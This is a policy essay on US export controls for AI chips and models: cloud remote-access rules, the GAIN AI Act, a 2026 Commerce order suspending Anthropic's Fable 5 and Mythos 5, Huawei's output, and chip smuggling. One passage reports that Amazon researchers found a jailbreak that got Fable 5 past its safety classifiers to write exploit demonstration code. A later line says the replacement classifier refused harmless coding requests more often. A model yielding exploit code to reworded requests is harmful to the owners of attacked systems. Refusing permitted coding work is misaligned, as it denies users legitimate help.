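For nearly twenty years, BIS has treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export, so Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and penalise companies that provide access without a licence. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects that cloud companies will have to check customers more closely, particularly those with possible ties to China, and keep records of individual transactions.

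The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Most House Republicans must therefore have supported it, which suggests that few of them saw customer checks as regulation they had to oppose. The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

BIS has found a way to restrict remote access to chips without a new law. It has clear authority over chip shipments, and the rule it issued in November makes the licence to ship chips to a data centre depend on who will rent them. Nvidia told customers that it would stop selling to any buyer that rents more than half of its chips to Chinese companies. BIS's limit is much stricter for a large data centre. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,000 to Chinese companies under Nvidia's rule, but BIS requires a licence at about 750. *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security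 and export control programs* (Moran, 2026) reports that Nvidia now supports a law that would authorise the remote-access rules.

Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer have proposed a lighter approach for cloud companies based in the United States. Their Cloud Security Act would let those companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting fits the light-touch preference for leaving decisions to companies, but a cloud company that earns millions of dollars from a customer has little reason to look for evidence that the customer is misusing its services.

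### Putting American buyers first

An export licence depends mainly on the foreign buyer, and American companies waiting for the same chips have no say in the decision. The version of the GAIN AI Act in the Senate's 2026 defence bill would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or another arms-embargoed country. Sellers would also have had to certify that they had no backlog of American orders and were not giving the foreign buyer better terms.

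Congress left the measure out of the final 2026 bill, and it is not among the three chip measures in the Senate's 2027 text. But BIS adopted much of the idea in its January 2026 rule, which requires Nvidia to make a promise about American orders before selling H200s to China.

Microsoft and Amazon, both major buyers of Nvidia's chips, supported the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia opposed it, saying that American customers were not short of chips and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide. Nvidia has since softened its position. Moran reports that it reaffirmed its support for giving the United States and its allies priority, but he does not say whether it would now accept the Act.

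Believers in free markets should find this measure the hardest of the chip bills to accept. Tracking and customer checks help BIS enforce an existing limit, but a priority rule lets the government decide which customers a private company serves first. Supporters can reply that Nvidia would face the rule only when it chose to sell to an embargoed country. The rule would also make chips easier for American start-ups to buy, which light-touch advocates might welcome.

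### Exports that never leave the country

BIS's controls on know-how also apply inside the United States. When an engineer there shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, the regulations treat this as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, known as a "deemed export". Without this rule, a Chinese company could send an engineer to the United States to learn what Nvidia may not send to China.

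The rule has been in force since the 1990s. It does not apply to colleagues who are American citizens or lawful permanent residents, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. An employer must therefore check the immigration status of everyone who will see controlled designs, and either get a licence for anyone the rule covers or keep the files away from them. Most Americans had no reason to notice the rule until June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied the idea behind it to a chatbot.

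### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that blocked requests that looked like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

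Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, for one of them, wrote code showing how to exploit it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

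On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The demand, whose wording is quoted in News Times (2026), covered deemed exports, so it applied even to foreign engineers in Anthropic's own offices. Because Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

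Lutnick's letter did not give details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but that this order did not follow such a process.

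The government explained the order later and in pieces. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks wrote on X the next day that officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, that chief executive Dario Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, as the office that assesses models. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said that a letter to a single company did not require such a review.

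The Council on Foreign Relations mentions another explanation, a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission.

Anthropic later tested other models and says that all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code that the jailbreak had produced. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is correct, the order denied foreign hackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

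On 26 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick let certain trusted organisations, including their foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Anthropic. S&P Global calls the outcome a partial reversal. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

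Anthropic also promised to expand officials' early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks to them quickly, and provide staff and computing power for government tests. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process in the June executive order. That pressure makes the process less voluntary than the order's wording suggests.

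Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other American companies to find every internal tool that could send a request to the two models, including software that automatically switched to the newest model. The companies also had to work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models through those tools. A Denver company could therefore have an export control problem if its Canadian programmer had access to a coding assistant that used one of the models.

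Graylin and Rosenwasser say that such a ban locks most engineers at American labs out of the labs' best models, because up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS's regulations let the agency tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision fits the order badly, because the order covered ordinary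 foreign users, such as British teachers, as well as Chinese spies.

Using a model also probably does not count as exporting it, since the user gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that the House would hardly have needed to pass the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had the power to control remote access.

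The government could answer that a rival can copy much of a model by distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to recovering source code from object code. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet BIS's regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he considers its legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He has also suggested that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they contain information someone needs to develop a restricted product. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such product. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's authority. The government lifted the controls a week later.

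### How light-touch advocates reacted

Most deregulatory advocates who commented disliked the order. Dean Ball called it "just baffling" that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar the British from using America's best models, according to Westfield's *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos* (2026).

Kevin Frazier at the Cato Institute made the fullest criticism of the order in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026), which measured it against four principles. First, people should be able to learn what the rules are, but the public heard about the order from Anthropic. Second, people should be able to adjust their conduct in advance, but no AI company had seen the order coming. Third, officials should act only where the law clearly lets them, and Frazier doubted that export law was meant to cover AI models. Fourth,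 like cases should be treated alike, but other companies offered models with advanced hacking abilities and had received no such order.

The newsletter Out of Control had warned against licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines. Its *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argues that the order is worse, because a drug company at least knows which tests it has to pass. It predicts that developers will hold back new models if officials can withdraw them without explanation. It also suggests that Anthropic may benefit in the end, because a formal licensing system will look reasonable by comparison. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* makes a similar prediction, and objects that officials used narrow export powers to stop Americans from using an American model at home.

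In Congress, Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, who had just backed the draft bill to override state AI laws, joined two Democrats in questioning the order. In a letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four asked Lutnick whether he had followed the statute's notice and review procedures, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first.

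Sacks, by contrast, defended the order, so he would let China buy American chips while stopping foreigners from using a particular American model.

Frazier and Out of Control both ask Congress to pass a framework for the most advanced models, with clear standards and procedures, which is a concession from people who usually resist new federal rules for AI. Neither article discusses chip controls, so these critics' anger at the order does not show that they oppose limits on what Nvidia can sell to China.

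### The right to compute

Some states have tried to limit their own governments' power to restrict computing. Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in 2025. It allows state and local bodies to restrict the ownership or use of computing equipment for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This resembles strict scrutiny, the test that American courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights, which governments usually fail. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislatures, has promoted a similar bill.

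The Montana law could not block the Chip Security Act, because it binds only the state's own authorities and federal law would override it anyway. But it is a good statement of what its supporters think the freedom to compute requires, so it offers a standard for judging chip tracking.

A judge would first decide whether tracking restricts anyone's use of a computer. A signal that shows which country a chip is in does not stop the owner from running any program, so the test might not apply. It might apply if a laboratory that keeps its machines off the internet for security had to connect them. The government could then argue that it has a compelling interest in keeping military technology from a rival, an argument courts readily accept.

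Necessity would be harder to prove, because the Act also accepts inspections and sworn statements, and the owner could argue that this makes continuous tracking unnecessary. The government could reply that the law is narrow because it lets the laboratory choose the method that suits it. If the duty covered only exported chips, very few Americans would have grounds to complain. Americans would have more grounds if Nvidia built tracking into every chip to avoid the cost of a second design, and then required its American customers to use it.

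The June order would do much worse. Americans lost two products they were using lawfully, and officials cited a risk about foreign military intelligence to justify restricting nearly every foreigner. The government's best defence would be that it never told Anthropic to cut off Americans. That is formally correct, but Anthropic had no other way to comply immediately.

### Lighter rules for safer chips

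Burga's proposal uses chip tracking as an incentive instead of a general requirement. The diffusion rule allowed companies in middle-group countries about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga thought this was too generous, because a smuggler could set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars and then order chips worth $42.5 million.

Burga wanted to cut the allowance to about 200 H100s in countries where diversion was likely, such as Malaysia and Singapore, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. In total processing performance, the measure BIS uses, the two limits would be 3,200,000 and 26,900,000. For a chip to qualify, its manufacturer would have to show that the chip could confirm its location or would be much less useful for restricted work, such as training powerful models, and that these features resisted tampering. BIS would judge each chip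 design once rather than every shipment. China and Russia would get no relief, because he thought a determined government might defeat any safeguard.

The allowance ended with the diffusion rule, but the principle could still apply to the licences BIS began requiring in November for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. For example, an exporter might need fewer licences if its chips reported their location.

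This approach should appeal to light-touch advocates more than a flat requirement would, because manufacturers can decline to take part and can invent better safeguards. Burga also argues that a flat requirement could force companies to install features before they are ready. But his version is lighter only compared with the tighter limit he wanted for ordinary chips. It would also encourage companies to build processors that someone else can slow down or switch off. An official who can do that to a chip in Malaysia might later want the same power over one in Texas.

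### How far the duties could spread

The fear of a slippery slope has some basis, because one of the Chip Security Act's sponsors already plans a stricter bill. The Act would let officials find a smuggled chip but not disable it. According to Infobae, Foster, the sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that next year he will propose requiring advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. If such a rule covered chips inside the United States, Americans would need permission to use computers they already owned. Out of Control describes the June order as part of the same trend towards central control of advanced computing.

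Supporters of the chip bills can answer that the duties are narrow. A chipmaker would have to know where its exported chips are, a cloud company would have to know who its customers are, and an exporter would have to know whether Americans are waiting for the same product. None of this requires a developer to prove that a model is safe or to wait for approval before releasing it. Banks have to identify their customers to prevent money laundering, and few people conclude from this that the government decides who may have a bank account. This answer works well for chip tracking and the GAIN AI Act, since neither depends on what an AI model can do.

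The order to Anthropic was different in kind because officials judged what a model could do and decided that foreigners should not have it. No one could separate foreign users from American ones in time, so the decision in effect denied the model to Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the result as a new precedent that a company needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. The order is about as clear an example of government supervision of AI development as a light-touch advocate could find.

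But Lutnick based the order on a 2018 statute and a regulation about military intelligence, not on chip tracking or customer checks. The statute and regulation would still be there if Congress rejected every chip bill. The danger comes mainly from the discretion that export laws already give the Commerce Department, including the power to act by private letter. Limiting those letters, for instance by requiring the department to publish them, give reasons and let a court review them, would do more to prevent a repeat than voting against location checks on chips.

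Mayer Brown reads the Remote Access Security Act as allowing BIS to regulate remote access to any item under its jurisdiction, not only to chips. If BIS or a court treated an AI model as such an item, the bill would provide the authority that the June order seemed to lack. An advocate who wants to keep Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips, but does not want officials deciding who may use a chatbot, has good reason to ask Congress to limit the bill to computing hardware.

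## The deregulatory case against the controls, and the evidence on their effects

Some advocates of light-touch AI regulation see the same faults in chip controls as in domestic AI rules. They argue that officials know too little to set good limits, that smugglers get around them, that Chinese suppliers replace American ones, and that American companies bear the cost. These critics usually still accept some limits on sales to China. They disagree with supporters mainly about how much a government can achieve by withholding chips.

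### Thierer's case for racing ahead

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, popularised permissionless innovation, so his view of the controls is good evidence of what the doctrine implies about them. Thierer (2025) explained that view to a House science subcommittee on 8 April 2025, at a hearing on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In January DeepSeek had released R1, an open model that competed with leading American ones at what looked like a fraction of the cost. A week later American shares lost about $1 trillion in value, $589 billion of it from Nvidia. Thierer admitted he was stunned. Ten months earlier he had told another committee that American developers were firmly in the lead.

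He concluded that "traditional containment strategies won't work" and that America had to win by staying at the technological frontier. His eight priorities for Congress included open-source AI, more energy, more skilled immigrants, and a federal law to override or pause state AI rules, but not chip controls. In an essay attached to his testimony, he suggested that the controls might only speed up Chinese chipmaking. He also criticised Biden's diffusion rule and a bill by Republican Senator Josh Hawley to ban trade in AI technology between the United States and China.

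But Thierer was a sceptic of the controls on China rather than an outright opponent, and he did not ask Congress to repeal them. He wrote in the same essay that hardware controls "will still play a role, at least in the short term", because they make it harder for Chinese developers to match American investment. He thought officials should put more effort into removing obstacles at home. He did not use his own exception for catastrophic risks to justify the controls, and treated them as a minor and probably temporary tool.

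Thierer expects China to evade AI treaties as well. He pointed out that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. But a treaty depends on Beijing keeping its word, whereas an export control applies first to American sellers, whom prosecutors in Texas or California can charge.

### Controlling the tools instead

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, criticizes the chip controls more harshly. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in spring 2025, calls Biden's policy largely a failure from the first day. ITIF accepts that American companies should not sell advanced AI technology to the Chinese military, but says that cutting them off from the whole Chinese market does more harm than good. It argues that chipmakers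 need customers around the world to pay for the next generation of chips, and that Chinese companies have more reason to develop replacements when they cannot buy American chips.

ITIF's main example is Huawei. TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip in Taiwan in 2019. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making the slightly better 910B there. Analysts expected a later version, the 910C, to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost.

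ITIF also complains that BIS restricted the H20 after Nvidia had designed it to comply with the rules. That is a fair objection to how BIS treats companies, but ITIF weakens it by describing the H20 as comparable to the H100. By BIS's measure, the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance.

ITIF takes nearly the opposite position on chipmaking tools. It praises the Biden administration for persuading Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced machines, and wants Trump to keep those limits, because "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." Dean Ball also focused on tools in his testimony to Congress. An advocate can therefore criticize the chip controls and still support strict export controls on the tools.

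Americans for Tax Reform (ATR), an anti-tax group, makes a similar case against the chip controls. James Erwin, its director of innovation policy, wrote in The Hill, "Export controls didn't stop China's progress — they subsidized it." He argued that China had responded to the controls with more than $150 billion in subsidies, and that Huawei was making "near-frontier" chips at scale and offering cloud services in nine major countries.

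Other deregulatory groups disagree. The Foundation for American Innovation, which warned against state AI laws in 2024, says the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools have delivered "extraordinary benefits". It also speaks well of the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, so it is a clearer example of holding both positions than a16z or R Street. At the Cato Institute, neither Huddleston's remarks on state laws nor Frazier's article on the Anthropic order takes a side on chip sales.

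### Sacks, Huang and Nvidia's interest

David Sacks and Jensen Huang were the critics with the most influence on policy. Sacks judges both domestic rules and chip controls by whether they help American companies beat Chinese ones. Thierer reports that after R1 came out, Sacks said Biden's 2023 order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He thinks chip controls have a similar effect, because America wins if the world runs on its technology.

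A year later Sacks opposed the AI Overwatch Act, which would give two congressional committees 30 days to review licences for advanced chips. *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* quotes a source who thought a coordinated media campaign against the bill had improved its chances of passing.

Huang has a large financial interest in chip sales to China. He told investors in 2025 that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*. Republican Senator John Kennedy skipped a meeting with him that December, saying he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on whether to sell chips to China. The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025) also reports Huang's claim that the restrictions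 had not slowed China. His factual claims may still be right, but they need independent support.

Huang set out his case most fully in a statement to House committees on 1 December 2026. He said limits on American suppliers give Huawei "a protected home market", where it can grow, improve its products and set technical standards before competing abroad. He compared this to 5G networks, in which Huawei became a leading supplier, according to Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*. He also accepted that the government should block some sales, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than anyone else.

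These critics are making familiar arguments about a different product:

| Objection | Against domestic AI rules | Against chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Officials know too little | A model's size says little about its risk | BIS restricted the H20 after Nvidia had designed it to comply |
| People evade the rules | Criminals and foreign developers ignore them | Smugglers deliver restricted chips, and Chinese companies rent them abroad |
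| Rivals fill the gap | Users switch to Chinese models | Huawei gains a protected home market |
| American companies pay | Developers spend money on compliance | Nvidia and AMD lose sales |

For chips, the second and third objections cannot both be fully true. A critic cannot consistently say that the controls keep almost no chips out of China and that they have given Huawei the whole Chinese market, because Huawei would have no protected market if smugglers could supply everything Chinese companies wanted. Both objections can be partly true, for example if smugglers supply some developers while large companies such as Tencent still run short.

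### The charge that fear of catastrophe drives the controls

Some opponents of the controls dismiss them as a project of "doomers", people who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe. Nvidia said in September 2025 that the diffusion rule was based on "doomer science fiction". The post that Sacks endorsed in January 2026 was more partisan and blamed the AI Overwatch Act on Trump's political opponents.

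The charge fits some prominent supporters. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has long warned that AI could cause disasters and wrote in January 2026 that not selling chips to China was the "right strategy". Mark Beall has compared the race for superintelligence to the Cuban missile crisis. Jake Sullivan would tighten the controls if superintelligence is achievable, though his main worry is which country achieves it first.

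Fear of an AI apocalypse does not seem to motivate most of the politicians who support the controls. Brian Mast talks about future wars, and David Feith about military power and the market for cloud services. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking tools were crucial to keeping America's technological lead. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none, and probably not all of the members who voted for it fear an AI apocalypse. People with that fear have helped to make the case for the controls, but they are only part of a much wider coalition, and their motives don't affect whether the controls work.

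### Huawei's output and quality

The claim that China can replace American chips depends on how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are. In July 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, told the Commerce Department that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, would make only 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that year. American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. On those figures, Huawei's output would be about 1.4 percent of the American total.

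That number is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* explains that it is based on the assumption that SMIC made 200,000 chips' worth of parts in 2024 and did not expand in 2025. The 14 million American processors may also vary greatly in power. But the estimates Feith cited for 2026 adjust for power and give a similar result, with Huawei producing roughly 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States. Both sets of figures come from supporters of the controls. Even if Huawei's production were five times as high as these figures, it would be about a tenth of America's.

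Erwin's claim that Huawei makes near-frontier chips therefore looks wrong about scale, while the evidence on quality is more mixed. If the 910C did match the H100, Huawei had caught up with a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, and Nvidia had since produced much faster ones.

It is also unclear how much of Huawei's progress was its own. In December 2025 Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that a recent improvement in Huawei's performance came from a chip obtained illegally, through shell companies, from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he expected Huawei's next chip to be worse because it would depend on Chinese factories alone. If he is right, the advance that critics cite as proof of substitution came partly from evading the controls. Moolenaar is an advocate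 too, and his claim about the next chip was a prediction.

His letter also cites press reports that Trump approved H200 sales partly because of Huawei's claimed gains. That supports the complaint that officials know too little, but it should worry both sides, since bad information can lead a government to loosen controls as easily as to tighten them.

Moolenaar's own proposal would require BIS to know even more. In July 2025 he suggested letting China buy American chips only slightly better than the best it could mass-produce, with the limit rising as Chinese factories improved. This partly answers the critics, because Nvidia could keep competing with Huawei for Chinese customers. But BIS would need accurate, frequent estimates of Huawei's production, which Huawei has a strong incentive to hide.

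### How much the controls caused

ITIF's figures also cast doubt on the claim that the controls created China's chip industry. The Chinese government set up a national chip fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, eight years before the 2022 controls. It added 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in 2024. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, has suggested that Chinese governments at all levels have probably spent as much on chips nearly every year since 2014 as America did through the whole CHIPS Act, its 2022 law subsidising domestic chip factories.

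China's 2024 chip fund was about 69 percent larger than the one before it, whereas the 2019 fund was 47 percent larger than the first. American pressure may explain some of that difference, but three funds are too few to show it. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 controls, so it would probably have spent heavily anyway.

Another problem with Huang's argument about a protected market is that Beijing protects the market itself. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales of H200 products that Washington had already licensed. If Chinese officials stop companies from buying Nvidia's chips so that they buy Huawei's instead, American permission to sell makes little difference. Huang could reply that years of American restrictions taught Beijing not to rely on Nvidia. That may be partly true, but lifting the controls now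 would not necessarily change Beijing's policy.

The financial adviser Louis-Vincent Gave compared Nvidia's strategy to a drug dealer's because it depends on hooking the customer first. Amodei argues that the strategy cannot work because China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever America does, and that selling chips in the meantime would just give China "a big boost". Beijing's behaviour in 2026 fits Amodei's account better than Huang's. It also suggests that allowing sales would have helped Chinese developers less than supporters of the controls feared, since Beijing would have turned some of the chips away.

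### What Chinese models show

Critics often treat good Chinese models, most famously DeepSeek's R1, as proof that the controls have failed. But DeepSeek had trained its models largely on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to fit the 2022 limits. Many Chinese companies bought the H800 before BIS restricted it in October 2023. R1 therefore shows that talented engineers could build an excellent model with slightly weakened American chips, but not that they could have done it without American chips.

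DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. Alibaba and Tencent executives have also complained of chip shortages. Such statements are better evidence of the controls' effects than an American politician's opinion, because a company has little reason to disclose a weakness to its investors. Executives might still exaggerate, for instance to explain a late product or to win a subsidy.

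Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that leading Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That gap is much smaller than one might expect if Huawei makes so few chips. Chinese developers have narrowed it with stockpiled and smuggled chips, rented computing power, distillation and clever engineering.

Critics can cite a seven-month gap as proof that containment does not work, while supporters can argue that the gap would have been two months without the controls. Test scores also don't measure how many people or machines can use a model at once. Two countries might have equally good models while one has enough chips to serve ten times as many users, and the controls affect this capacity more directly than they affect model quality.

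### The November 2026 licence records

Government records provide the clearest evidence of Chinese demand. On 19 November 2026 Mast used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish data on applications to sell AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked to ship about 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved 879,868, or roughly 26 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X.

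The US approved sales of 150,000 chips to Tencent, half from each supplier. It also approved 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The Pentagon lists all four as companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the former official Chris McGuire called this share "astonishing". The companies' presence on the Pentagon's list makes the government's claim of careful screening harder to believe, although it does not show that they would give their chips to the army.

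The approvals were large compared with Huawei's production. An H200 does 8-bit arithmetic at about 44 percent of the speed of a B300, Nvidia's newer chip. Counting every approved chip as an H200, the total was equivalent to about 387,000 B300s, and the AMD chips among them would raise it further. By the estimates Feith cited, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. Six months of approvals could therefore have given Chinese companies two to six times as much computing power as Huawei would produce in a year, though only about 6 percent of American output.

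Approved orders were not necessarily delivered, however, and the records mark the listed ones as "not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China. AMD said only that it complies with American law. The public record therefore does not show how many of the 879,868 chips arrived, and the number may be close to zero.

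The requests undercut Sacks's remark that China was "not desperate for our chips". Even if some applicants asked for more than they expected to sell, requests to export 3.4 million chips show that Chinese customers want them. But Beijing's restrictions suggest that the Chinese government and Chinese companies want different things. Tencent may badly need Nvidia's chips while officials in Beijing would rather it waited for Huawei's.

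### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smugglers have moved restricted chips. In December 2025, on the day Trump said he would allow H200 sales, the Justice Department announced a case over at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Savov reports in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* that the owner of a Houston company had pleaded guilty and that officials had detained two other men. The department alleged that the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "Sandkyan", before shipping the chips.

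By November 2026, prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, with allegations covering billions of dollars' worth of chips. These cases show that smuggling is serious, but they don't measure its full extent because they include only the people who were caught. A rise in charges could mean more smuggling or better enforcement.

The largest suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought chips from Nvidia. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives the government's timeline. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. Officials from BIS and Singapore inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief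 executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges against the company or its former chief executive in their joint statement of November 2026.

Newspapers have reported more than the government has confirmed. One investigation in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. The New York Times later reported that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia blacklisted its parent. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, Nvidia claims it had the Commerce Department's permission for shipments to Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies breaking the law.

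Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public admission that smugglers had taken the chips to China. In a Bloomberg interview a year earlier, he had said that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

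Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. Nvidia had tried to check its chips at Megaspeed's data centres, where they sat in boxes for weeks or months. Huang said Nvidia eventually suspected that Megaspeed did not want it to inspect every box (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list. House members said that Huang had described Teter as responsible for complying with export controls, but that Teter had told them he was not.

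| Claim | Evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips to China | Huang's testimony; criminal cases, including a guilty plea | Huang accepts it |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Suspicious activity; press investigations | Under criminal investigation; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Nvidia supplied a Megaspeed subsidiary after June 2025 | The New York Times' report | Nvidia says it had official permission for shipments to Megaspeed |
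| Nvidia knowingly sold chips to smugglers | Accusations by politicians | Huang denies it; a source told WKYU that Nvidia is not considered a target |

The hearing helped both sides of the argument about controls. Huang said the chips were diverted "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", which supports the critics' view that the state cannot police a long supply chain. But Nvidia had for years argued against more rules on the grounds that no chips were being diverted, and it can no longer make that argument. Megaspeed's reluctance to open its boxes is also a good argument for technology that lets a chip report its own location.

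### What the controls cost American companies

ITIF reports that the April 2025 restriction on the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the government's own limits, cost the company $5.5 billion. That was only about 4 percent of the revenue Nvidia reported for the financial year ending in January 2025, which had more than doubled from the previous year to $130.5 billion.

About $17 billion of that revenue came from China. Nvidia spent about $13 billion on research and development in the same year, so it could have lost every Chinese customer and still had more than enough money to develop its next chips. ITIF's argument that companies need foreign markets to pay for research is reasonable in general, but it fits Nvidia poorly during a boom when American companies were buying almost every chip it could supply. The argument would fit better if American demand fell, and it already fits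 smaller chipmakers better.

The $50 billion that Huang mentioned is an estimate of the whole Chinese AI market. Nvidia would have had to share that market with Huawei and whatever other companies Beijing favoured, so the figure is also not a measure of what the controls cost.

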